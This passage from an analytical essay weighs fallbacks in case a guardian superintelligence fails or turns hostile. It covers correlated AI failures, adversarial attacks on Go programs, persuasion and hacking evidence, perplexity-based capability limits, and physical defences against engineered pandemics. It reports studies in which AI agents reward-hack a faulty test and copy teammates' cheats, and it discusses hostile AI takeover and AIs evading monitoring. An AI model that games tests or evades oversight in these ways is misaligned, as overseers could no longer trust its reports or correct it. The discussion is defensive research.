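Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed together on 5.2 per cent of the maths problems, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the finding is based on only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

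The studies make it unsafe to assume that AIs will fail independently just because different companies made them. However, the studies tested models on exam questions and forecasts, which are very different from running a waterworks. Two models that misread the same law might still crash for different reasons.

### Faults that pass from one AI to another

A fallback might also inherit a fault from the guardian, particularly if its builders trained it on text that the guardian had written. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that other researchers reported in 2025. A "teacher" model that had been told to love cats wrote lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to prefer cats too, even though the lists never mentioned them.

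Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to a model, and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the wording of the instructions. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in about half of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13 per cent when given none. Hidden signals therefore seem an unreliable way for a guardian to shape its backup. Ordinary influence is probably the bigger worry, because an AI trained on a guardian's reports would learn whatever mistakes they openly contained.

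AIs can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work.

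Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one still copied the idea. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating across the networks from 30 to 12 per cent. If a guardian began to mark safety checks as done without doing them, a weaker AI kept as a fallback might start doing the same if it read the same records.

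Vaid's results also suggest a remedy, as people could start a clean copy of the fallback that had never seen the guardian's records. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem. The figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record. The choice of model also matters, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results do not show how often such habits would arise in practice.

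### Whether anyone could make the fallback loyal

Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that there would be any loyal AI to fall back on. In the darker ending of his *AI 2027* scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company believes it has. He imagines academics or a small company might work out how to make a trustworthy human-level AI in 2028, but too late to matter. His co-author Eli Lifland replied that whether people can tell if an AI is loyal may matter more. A hostile AI would then have to stop people from learning how to tell, perhaps for a long time.

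If Kokotajlo is right, the guardian and the fallback share the most serious cause of failure, which is that people do not know how to give an AI the goals they want. Building the fallback on different chips or at a different company would not fix this. A disloyal fallback could also make an outage much more dangerous. The guardian would probably have kept weaker AIs in check while it was running, but once it stopped, the fallback might be the most capable system in the world.

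Anyone who deliberately builds a guardian must believe they can make an AI loyal. If they are right, the same method should work on a weaker system. If they are wrong, people will need a fallback that does not depend on that method, which favours tools that need very little loyalty. A program that predicts the shape of a protein or plans delivery routes has no long-term aims that could conflict with those of its users. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system that also lacks such aims but can answer almost any question.

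The objection is therefore strongest against a general assistant that acts on its user's behalf and weakest against narrow tools, which could do much of the work during an outage. Narrow tools would probably not be enough against a hostile guardian, so people would need general systems whose loyalty they could not confirm.

### What would show that a fallback is independent enough

The fallback does not have to be perfectly independent of the guardian. If each system had a 5 per cent chance of failing and people could accept a 1 per cent chance of both failing, b could be as high as 16 per cent. The fallback's practical value depends on how well it handles the cases that the guardian gets wrong.

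Suppose planners run both systems through n simulated outbreaks and the two never fail together. The planners can then be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of joint failure is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.7 per cent would take about 430 tests, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude for similar reasons that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. But a fallback can be useful at a much lower standard, because people need it only if the guardian has already failed.

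The tests have to be realistic and include hard cases, since the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students each passed 200 tests that did not reveal the mistakes they shared. Planners could also plant errors, such as a corrupted virus sequence given to the guardian, and see whether the fallback notices. Neither AI should mark the results. Laboratory measurements avoid a bias that Kim and colleagues found in AI judges, which gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

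Planners can also look for shared causes directly. Rausand and Lundteigen list the usual ones, including the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. For a fallback AI, good signs would be:

- training data collected before the guardian existed
- a different type of model from a different developer
- its own chips, power supply and maintenance crew
- stored copies in several countries, whose holders can compare them to detect tampering
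- no access to the guardian's working records

A list like this can reveal shared causes but cannot prove that there are none. Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that one standard engineering checklist has ambiguous questions and seemingly arbitrary scores.

Testing the two systems together also lets the guardian study its backup, which would be dangerous if the guardian later turned hostile. People could keep a second fallback that the guardian had never encountered and test it offline on recorded cases that the guardian got wrong.

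## How large a gap in ability defenders can make up for

In an outage, a weaker AI or a team of human experts would have no opponent. In a hostile failure, they would face a more capable one, and their chances would depend on the gap in ability between them and the superintelligence. Carlsmith's hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent implies that nothing else can make up for that gap. Buterin and the RAND researchers think that preparation and physical barriers could make up for some of it.

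Nobody can test this on a real superintelligence. But weaker players have beaten stronger ones at chess and Go, and there is some evidence from war, persuasion and hacking.

### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, people can set the size of a handicap exactly. Volunteers have trained special versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program that plays far better than any human, to start the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Chess ratings then show how good a human must be to draw level. A player rated D points below an opponent should score on average

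1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Someone 400 points behind should therefore score about 9 points in 100 games. An international master typically has a rating of about 2400, and a strong grandmaster about 2600.

In January 2025 the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight long games over three days against the version of Leela that starts without a knight. He won two, lost one and drew five (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). The program spent only one to one and a half seconds on each move. The day after the match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played it at the same handicap with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He lost 8.5 to 0.5.

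Other grandmasters also struggled in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes an earlier match in which a grandmaster named Liang lost six of 14 games, all of them at Caruana's time limit. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 in fast games against the version of Leela without a knight. According to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura expected the version without a rook to be much easier, but he lost to that version 9.5–4.5.

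Long games in which the program started without a rook were closer. At a Jerusalem club in November 2025, 17 players rated between 1900 and 2463 played 31 such games for prize money. The program won 18, drew eight and lost five, though it was running on one home computer and playing up to 12 games at once. In each of its losses, the opponent's move accuracy was at least 97 per cent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in long games an international master should break even against the program when it starts without a rook, and a strong grandmaster when it starts without a knight.

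In 2026 the organisers of the Leela odds challenges offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead against the chess program Leela Chess Zero in fast games in which the program started without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

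Extra material can make up for a large gap in skill, and time to think can make up for even more. According to the Jerusalem post, the difference between fast and slow play is about 600 rating points when the program lacks a rook. A player rated 600 points below an opponent should score only about 3 per cent of the available points. Human defenders would therefore gain a great deal from anything that slowed a conflict down, such as a rule that two people must approve each shipment from a laboratory. They would also gain from keeping the conflict simple. The Jerusalem winners traded off pieces until the position was easy to understand, while the program won by keeping the position complicated until its opponent made a mistake.

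The handicap needed for an even match has also been growing. For decades, a master with an extra rook could easily beat any program in a long game. Programs have improved partly because networks were trained specifically to play with missing pieces. A hostile AI that began with few resources might likewise become much better at fighting from a disadvantage. A former guardian would be in an even stronger position, since it would begin with more resources than its human opponents.

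### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe and does not defend it until it is too late.

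The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined ten million simulated continuations before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the flaw by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports on two rounds of these repairs. Researchers retrained an old attacker against the version from December 2023, and it won 65 per cent of games. The developer then added that attacker's games to the training. After more retraining, the attacker formed a larger, more oblong ring and won 56 per cent of games against the version from May 2024. The original attack had won more often against the unrepaired program, so the repairs helped, but the program still lost in positions that a human would find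 easy.

KataGo's weakness is probably the best evidence that a mind can be far better than humans overall and still have a weakness that humans can use. A superintelligence might have such weaknesses too. However, a computer found KataGo's weakness by playing a huge number of games against a copy of it. Humans then learned it from the computer rather than discovering it through skilled play. Defenders hoping to do the same to a guardian AI would need a copy of the guardian to practise on, and running that copy would be extremely dangerous.

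### Why games favour the weaker side

A chess player who starts a rook ahead knows that the program can gain another rook only by promoting a pawn, because the rules are fixed and known. In a real conflict, a superintelligence could invent a weapon or bribe a guard, and the defenders might not even know that the conflict had begun. A lead in factories or soldiers is worth much less if the superintelligence can make them irrelevant.

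Games also let the weaker side try again. If defenders have a chance q of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, their chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Xiong could recover from a bad first day, but people who lost control of the world to a hostile guardian would probably not get a second chance. If the AI can probe the defences unnoticed, it can make repeated attempts, and its overall chance of success grows with each one, as it does for Cotton-Barratt's museum thief.

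The programs also did not adapt while people studied them. The version that played without a rook in Jerusalem used a network trained a year earlier, though its developers had improved how it searched for moves. A patient human can find an opening that works against such a program and use it again. KataGo changed between the studies only when its developer retrained it. A superintelligence that noticed a losing pattern could correct it during the conflict, so defenders might be able to use each trick only once.

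Because of these differences, the results from games suggest better odds for defenders than they would have in a hostile failure. The results are still evidence against the strongest version of the sceptics' case, that superior intelligence is enough to win from any starting position. Strong players sometimes lose when they have too few resources, and a hostile AI confined to a few computers, without allies or robots, might be in that situation.

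### Conquests by small forces

In historical contests without fixed rules, invaders have sometimes succeeded despite being vastly outnumbered. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire with a small expedition, and Francisco Pizarro seized control of the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used better ships and cannon to force concessions from much larger states around the Indian Ocean.

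As in the comparison with the cavalry of 1825, the winners were no more intelligent than the losers. That makes these conquests alarming, since a superintelligence might have greater intelligence as well as better weapons and organisation. But Cortés and Pizarro also had a lot of help. Cortés recruited allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. Pizarro arrived after disease and a civil war had weakened the Incas, and by capturing the emperor Atahualpa he took over a chain of command that already controlled millions of people.

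This suggests that a divided society with a powerful centre is easier to conquer than its size would indicate. A world that had handed its police, power grids and communications to a guardian AI would have such a centre, and the guardian would already control it. Local control, one of Buterin's conditions for a successful defence, would leave an attacker no such centre to seize.

Armies with better technology have also lost wars. At Adwa in 1896, a much larger Ethiopian army defeated an Italian invasion, partly because many of the Ethiopians carried modern rifles bought from abroad. People facing a hostile AI could similarly use tools designed by stronger researchers or rival AIs, if somebody outside the hostile AI's control was willing to supply them. Small forces also win less often than famous conquests suggest, because people tell the story of Cortés more often than those of failed expeditions.

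### Persuasion and hacking

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. It was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

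But coached experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. As in chess, restricting the stronger side closed the gap. Officials who had to consult a possibly hostile AI could limit it to one short message a day, though a superintelligence might find better arguments to put in that message.

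Hidden persuasion has so far worked much less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, some got a version instructed to argue subtly against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary). A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

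That is encouraging for people who fear that an AI could secretly reshape public opinion, because open persuasion is easier to notice and regulate. However, a slow failure could last much longer than eight weeks. There is no evidence that the small effect would keep adding up at the same rate, and people might stop listening, but if it did, opinions would shift by more than two standard deviations in ten years. A trusted guardian would also have less need for secrecy.

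In hacking, AI has so far mostly made old methods easier to use. In early November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, and denied that AI had "invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

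A week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.

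The November judgement therefore describes criminals using cheap tools, and the strongest models could already do more. It still shows that a far less skilled defender can stop most attacks by doing ordinary security work properly. A hospital can install an update without being as clever as the person who found the flaw. But someone has to find and fix the flaw first, and a former guardian could keep the flaws it finds secret.

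### How long a lead would be decisive

Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose, while Davidson thinks the years needed to install equipment make such a lag unimportant. Kokotajlo says in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, even while AI was improving very rapidly. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months.

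Davidson expects a takeover to require years of physical construction too, so a company with the second-best AI could use that time to catch up. He therefore sees rival projects as protection, since it might be enough for one of them to build a trustworthy AI.

The two views partly concern different quantities. The gap in ability is the lead in months multiplied by the speed of progress. The best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, according to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. At that rate, a six-month lead is a gap of about 8 points. On Anthropic's version of the index, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, are 22 points apart. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would be a gap of 83 points, nearly four times the difference between those models.

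Davidson's argument works only if the attack takes about as long to build as the defence. That seems reasonable for an army of robots. But one laboratory might make a pathogen in weeks, while fitting air filters in the world's buildings could take many years, so construction delays would hurt the defenders far more than the attacker. Kokotajlo's scenario also assumes that AI makes construction much faster.

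Neither view is very reassuring about an established guardian, which would already have robots and factories. The dispute matters most for the period before anyone builds such a guardian.

### Limiting the gap on purpose

People could also choose to limit the gap. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but before passing each one, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman want limits even on a well-behaved AI because something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence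 to Keep Humans in Control*).

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

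perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure a few days earlier, in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

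On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but argued that the measure misses too much. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). By his figures, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o3 scores 149 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

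Kaplan also warns that companies could make their perplexity look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents of AI misbehavior (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies.

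The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, thinks even the simple limit on pre-training perplexity would be better than nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) give an extreme example of cheating, in which a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so that a company that broke the limit could leap ahead. Ivanov estimates from 19 open-weight models that ability rises about 52 per cent as fast as usual when perplexity stays the same. If the most advanced models behave similarly, a limit might halve the speed of progress.

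None of these measures shows how large a gap human defenders could cope with, because that also depends on their air filters, spare power stations and weaker AIs. Altman and Brockman's principle that limits may loosen as humans become more capable is a reason to build human fallback capacity before a more powerful AI. Like the weaker AI nannies that Turchin and colleagues describe, a guardian kept close to human level would miss some threats, but people could more easily check it during a slow failure and replace it after an outage.

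### What would change each side's mind

In a useful experiment, researchers would give an attacking team a stronger AI and a defending team a weaker one, along with control of a realistic copy of a power station or laboratory. They would then widen the gap between the AIs and record how much extra time, equipment or physical control the defenders needed to hold out. The attackers could adapt, and each defending team would get only one try.

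If the advantage defenders need levelled off as the gap in ability grew, sceptics should become less confident that superior intelligence always wins. If it kept rising until no realistic advantage was enough, Buterin and others who hope to defend against a hostile AI should stop funding resistance and spend the money on preventing hostile failure. Chess could provide weaker evidence for the second conclusion. If a program regularly beat top grandmasters in long games after starting without its queen, that would show that even an enormous material advantage and plenty of time can be insufficient.

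Kokotajlo and Davidson would learn most from measuring how long it takes to turn an AI's design for a new weapon or defence into working equipment in thousands of places. If defences still took years while AI-designed weapons took weeks, Davidson would have to accept that a six-month lead could be decisive. Kokotajlo would have less reason to fear a short lead if both remained slow even with the best AI in charge.

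## Whether simple measures could stop an engineered pathogen

An engineered pandemic is one of the hardest tests for human backup, because making a pathogen takes less time than making the defences against it. Andrew Snyder-Beattie thinks people could withstand one with masks, air filters and other simple equipment, provided they bought and tested most of it in advance. He set out this plan in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, when he ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent within the lifetimes of people now alive.

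### Why a list of diseases is not enough

One way to prepare for pandemics is to list dangerous diseases and develop a vaccine or drug for each. This works fairly well against natural diseases, but an attacker can pick a pathogen that is not on the list or alter one that is. Soviet weapons scientists created plague that resisted 16 kinds of antibiotics and worked on combining smallpox with Ebola. Australian researchers who were trying to sterilise mice added one gene to mousepox, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated animals.

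Attacks can also be far cheaper than vaccines. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. A scientist later made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. The ratio is 10,000 to 1, and would still be 1,000 to 1 if an attacker had to spend ten times as much.

A vaccine designed after the outbreak began would probably come too late to stop the first wave. Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year. Health organisations hope to cut this to 100 days, but the Omicron variant infected about 80 per cent of China's population within six weeks.

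Snyder-Beattie therefore starts from what every pathogen has to do. It must physically enter a body, and to cause a global catastrophe it must reach a great many bodies. He concedes that if an attacker and a defender could both release whatever they liked into a box with one person inside, the attacker would probably win. But if ten people sat in ten connected boxes, the defender could put up walls after the first infection. His plan has "four pillars":

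- personal protective equipment, mainly masks
- hardened buildings, where people can safely take the masks off
- detection that does not require knowing the pathogen in advance
- medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, designed once scientists know what is spreading

The first three keep people alive and society running while scientists work on the fourth. In a RAND report, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) judged the physical defences plausible for the United States. They assumed a nearly worst-case pathogen but also a nearly best-case society, with fast-moving officials and wide public compliance. They therefore assessed whether the equipment could work, and people might still fail to use it.

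### What two good masks can do

Snyder-Beattie prefers elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. He focuses on what people inhale because the lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes, healthy skin is a good barrier, and goggles are easy to improvise.

A well-fitted respirator lets through about 1 per cent of particles. If it has no exhalation valve, it also filters the air its wearer breathes out. When an infected person and a healthy person both wear one, the share of particles that gets from one to the other is

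1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles, because there is a limit to how many particles a person can breathe out.

The weak point is the time people spend without masks. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 15 others, and masks cover a share c of the contact between people. The average number of new infections per case is then

R = 15 × (1 − c + c/10,000)

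An outbreak shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which here requires blocking more than about 93 per cent of transmission. If people spent 16 hours a day near others and every minute were equally risky, they could spend about 64 of those minutes unmasked. With worse masks that let through 10 per cent in each direction, the limit would fall only to about 55 minutes. Once masks are fairly good, providing a safe place to eat therefore helps more than improving the filters.

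Masks also have practical problems: beards break the seal, speech is harder to understand, and moisture collects inside. Snyder-Beattie says the model he demonstrated fits 90 per cent of faces at the first attempt, but he had never worn one for a full working week. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that masks had not stopped Covid-19. Snyder-Beattie answered that there had been too few of them, and that people would try much harder if infection were usually fatal. His claim about effort is reasonable but untested, and fear could also keep essential workers at home.

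### How many masks people need, and how many they have

Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to maintain power, water, food and hospitals range from about 12 million to 50 million. The higher figure comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. Wiblin paid about $50 for each of his respirators, and Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that mass production could lower the price to $10. One respirator per worker would therefore cost $120 million to $500 million at $10 each, or $600 million to $2.5 billion at $50 each. For comparison, Snyder-Beattie says the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence.

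Based on testing so far, the masks should last 20 years in storage, though Snyder-Beattie would like more testing. A $10 mask would then cost 50 cents per year of protection. He estimates that masks for everyone on Earth would cost $50 billion if the price fell to $5 each, and suggests $100 billion as a more cautious figure.

Existing mask stockpiles would not last long. In 2022 the US national stockpile held 540 million disposable N95 masks, which filter at least 95 per cent of particles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this is about ten days' supply. If 50 million workers each used one disposable mask a day, they would need about 9 billion for six months. With reusable masks they would need only 50 million, because one set of filters lasts six months.

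The Center for Health Security (2025), at Johns Hopkins University, warns that relying on disposable masks leaves the country competing with everyone else for the same limited foreign supply. The Center for Health Security (2024) had recommended that the government start by buying 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, enough to cover 0.4 per cent of 50 million workers.

Snyder-Beattie knew of no large order apart from one by the US Department of Defense. The signs from 2026 are mixed. *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile* (Hornbeck, 2026) reports that Britain will keep building its stocks of protective equipment as part of a £1 billion health plan. In June the US Defense Health Agency asked suppliers how they might store and manage up to 9 million N95s, but its *Market Research for Vendor-Managed Inventory of Pandemic PPE and Medical Supplies* (2026) was only an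 inquiry. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two- or three-year campaign to persuade just one government to buy enough good masks for its critical workers.

Stored masks also need checking. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) summarises advice published in November 2026 by NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute. NIOSH advises managers to take 40 masks at random from each production lot, put them through three pass-or-fail laboratory tests, and check the storage conditions if any fail. If all 40 pass, managers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 7.5 per cent of the lot are faulty. That is good enough for a large workforce, but any one worker could still have a faulty mask.

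The reusable mask market has also had a setback. Snyder-Beattie demonstrated the EM Pro, whose one-piece silicone body is easy to manufacture. AIHA's *NIOSH Grants Request from Reusable Respirators to Rescind One Approval* (March 2026) reported that Reusable Respirators had voluntarily given up US approval for its ElastoMaskPro, probably the same product. The announcement gave no reason, so it is not evidence that the mask failed. But nobody may now sell or use it as an approved respirator, and a government that had chosen it for its whole stockpile would be left without US-approved masks.

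### Cleaning the air indoors

Masks help only when people know they should wear them. Filters and lamps built into buildings work all the time, even before anyone has noticed an outbreak. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Telling people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, might cut it by 3, and a modest boost to immune defences in the airways by 1.5. Together these give

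4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Textbooks usually say that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would bring this down to between 0.67 and 1, so an outbreak would shrink or at worst stay level.

This result leaves little room for error. If a fifth of transmission happened in buildings without the better air, the first factor would fall from 4 to 2.5 and the total to about 11. Each measles case would then infect between 1.1 and 1.6 others, so the outbreak would grow. An engineered virus might also spread more easily than measles. But Buterin says his figures are far from the best possible, and people could add masks once they knew about the outbreak.

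Patel and colleagues have a more modest goal for essential workplaces: masks, plus air cleaning equivalent to replacing all the air 2.5 times an hour. Ultraviolet lamps could help, but Snyder-Beattie doubts that anyone could install them everywhere within two years. For an emergency, he is more interested in glycol vapours, which theatres use in fog machines. They seem to kill microbes by drying them out and damaging their membranes. The United States already makes triethylene glycol for the gas industry, in quantities large enough to treat all the country's industrial floor space and many homes. People could spread it with humidifiers or wet towels.

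Studies in the 1940s found that glycol vapour could reduce airborne microbes by a factor of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects only about 30 in a real building, because fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away. A newer chamber test, *Impact of test methodology on the efficacy of triethylene glycol (Grignard Pure)*, found that it inactivated up to 99.9 per cent of an airborne test virus in 90 minutes, and up to 99 per cent on surfaces. If the virus died at a steady rate, half of it would be gone every nine minutes. For a pathogen drifting in from outdoors, the indoor reduction would then be roughly

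1 + k/a = 1 + 4.6/0.5 ≈ 10

Here k is the hourly rate at which the vapour kills the virus, and a is how many times per hour outdoor air replaces the indoor air. A tenfold reduction is useful but less than Snyder-Beattie hopes for, and the reduction would be smaller in a draughty house.

Killing a virus in a test chamber also doesn't prove that a product prevents infection in people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the glycol product Grignard Pure an emergency exemption for use in certain indoor spaces in six states. Yet the EPA's guidance on testing air sanitizers says experiments show that these products do not protect animals from airborne infection. The guidance is undated and covers air sanitizers in general, so it doesn't settle whether modern glycol systems prevent infection, but planners should want infection trials before relying on one.

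A home-made clean room might protect people better. A fan pushes air into the building through a fine filter, which keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air flows out through any cracks instead of in. Laboratories already use plastic sheeting, filters and careful handling to keep alive mice that have no working immune system. Snyder-Beattie says about 60 per cent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough for the job, and that people might be able to make filters from fibreglass insulation.

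He admits that nobody has properly tested this and says "someone needs to test it". Some people have started on the practical side. *Surviving mirror life* is a manual by a specialist who has measured leaks in thousands of buildings. *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, by a blogger called chillphysicsenjoyer, describes an attempt to seal and pressurise a British flat with insulation foam. Neither is a controlled trial. Researchers could learn a lot cheaply by releasing harmless particles outside several ordinary houses and counting how many get in.

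### What thirty days' warning is worth

Some pathogens spread for a long time before anyone feels ill. HIV typically takes eight to ten years to cause severe symptoms, and it had been circulating for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s. An airborne virus that behaved the same way could infect most of the world before people knew they needed to wear masks.

The main defence is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular diseases. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, uses it on wastewater from more than 20 places in the United States and nose swabs from people in Boston.

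If infections double every three days, the time between detection at a share f of the population and infection of everyone is

t = 3 × log₂(1/f) days

If an outbreak that doubles every three days is detected when 0.1 per cent of people are infected, about 30 days remain before it reaches everyone, since infections must double ten times to grow a thousandfold. Real outbreaks slow down as fewer people remain to infect, so there might be a little longer. But about 8 million people worldwide would already be carrying the pathogen, and an outbreak that began with one person would have been spreading undetected for about 69 days.

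In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected the Observatory to be able to detect outbreaks at the 1 per cent level by the end of the year, which he called "not very good". That would leave about 20 days. Detecting an outbreak at a tenth of that level would add another ten days but require roughly ten times as much sequencing. To give enough warning, Patel and colleagues recommend reading 145 billion short genetic fragments a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, along with 16 million longer ones from 10,000 volunteers.

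Thirty days is too short to develop a vaccine, even if the 100-day target is met. It is long enough to hand out existing masks, but probably too short to manufacture more. Detection therefore adds little unless people already have a stockpile of masks, and the stockpile is nearly useless against a silent infection that goes undetected.

The method could also miss some pathogens. Technicians often filter out bacteria to make viruses easier to find, so they could miss a new bacterium. An attacker might redesign a virus so that its genes looked unfamiliar. Snyder-Beattie argues that checking whether a sequence is dangerous should be easier than designing it, but this is a hope about future tools.

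### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and immune systems have evolved to recognise those forms. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms, so they might multiply in the blood almost undetected, feeding on the few nutrients that have no handedness. They could infect many animals and possibly plants. Snyder-Beattie compares the result to everyone living without an immune system.

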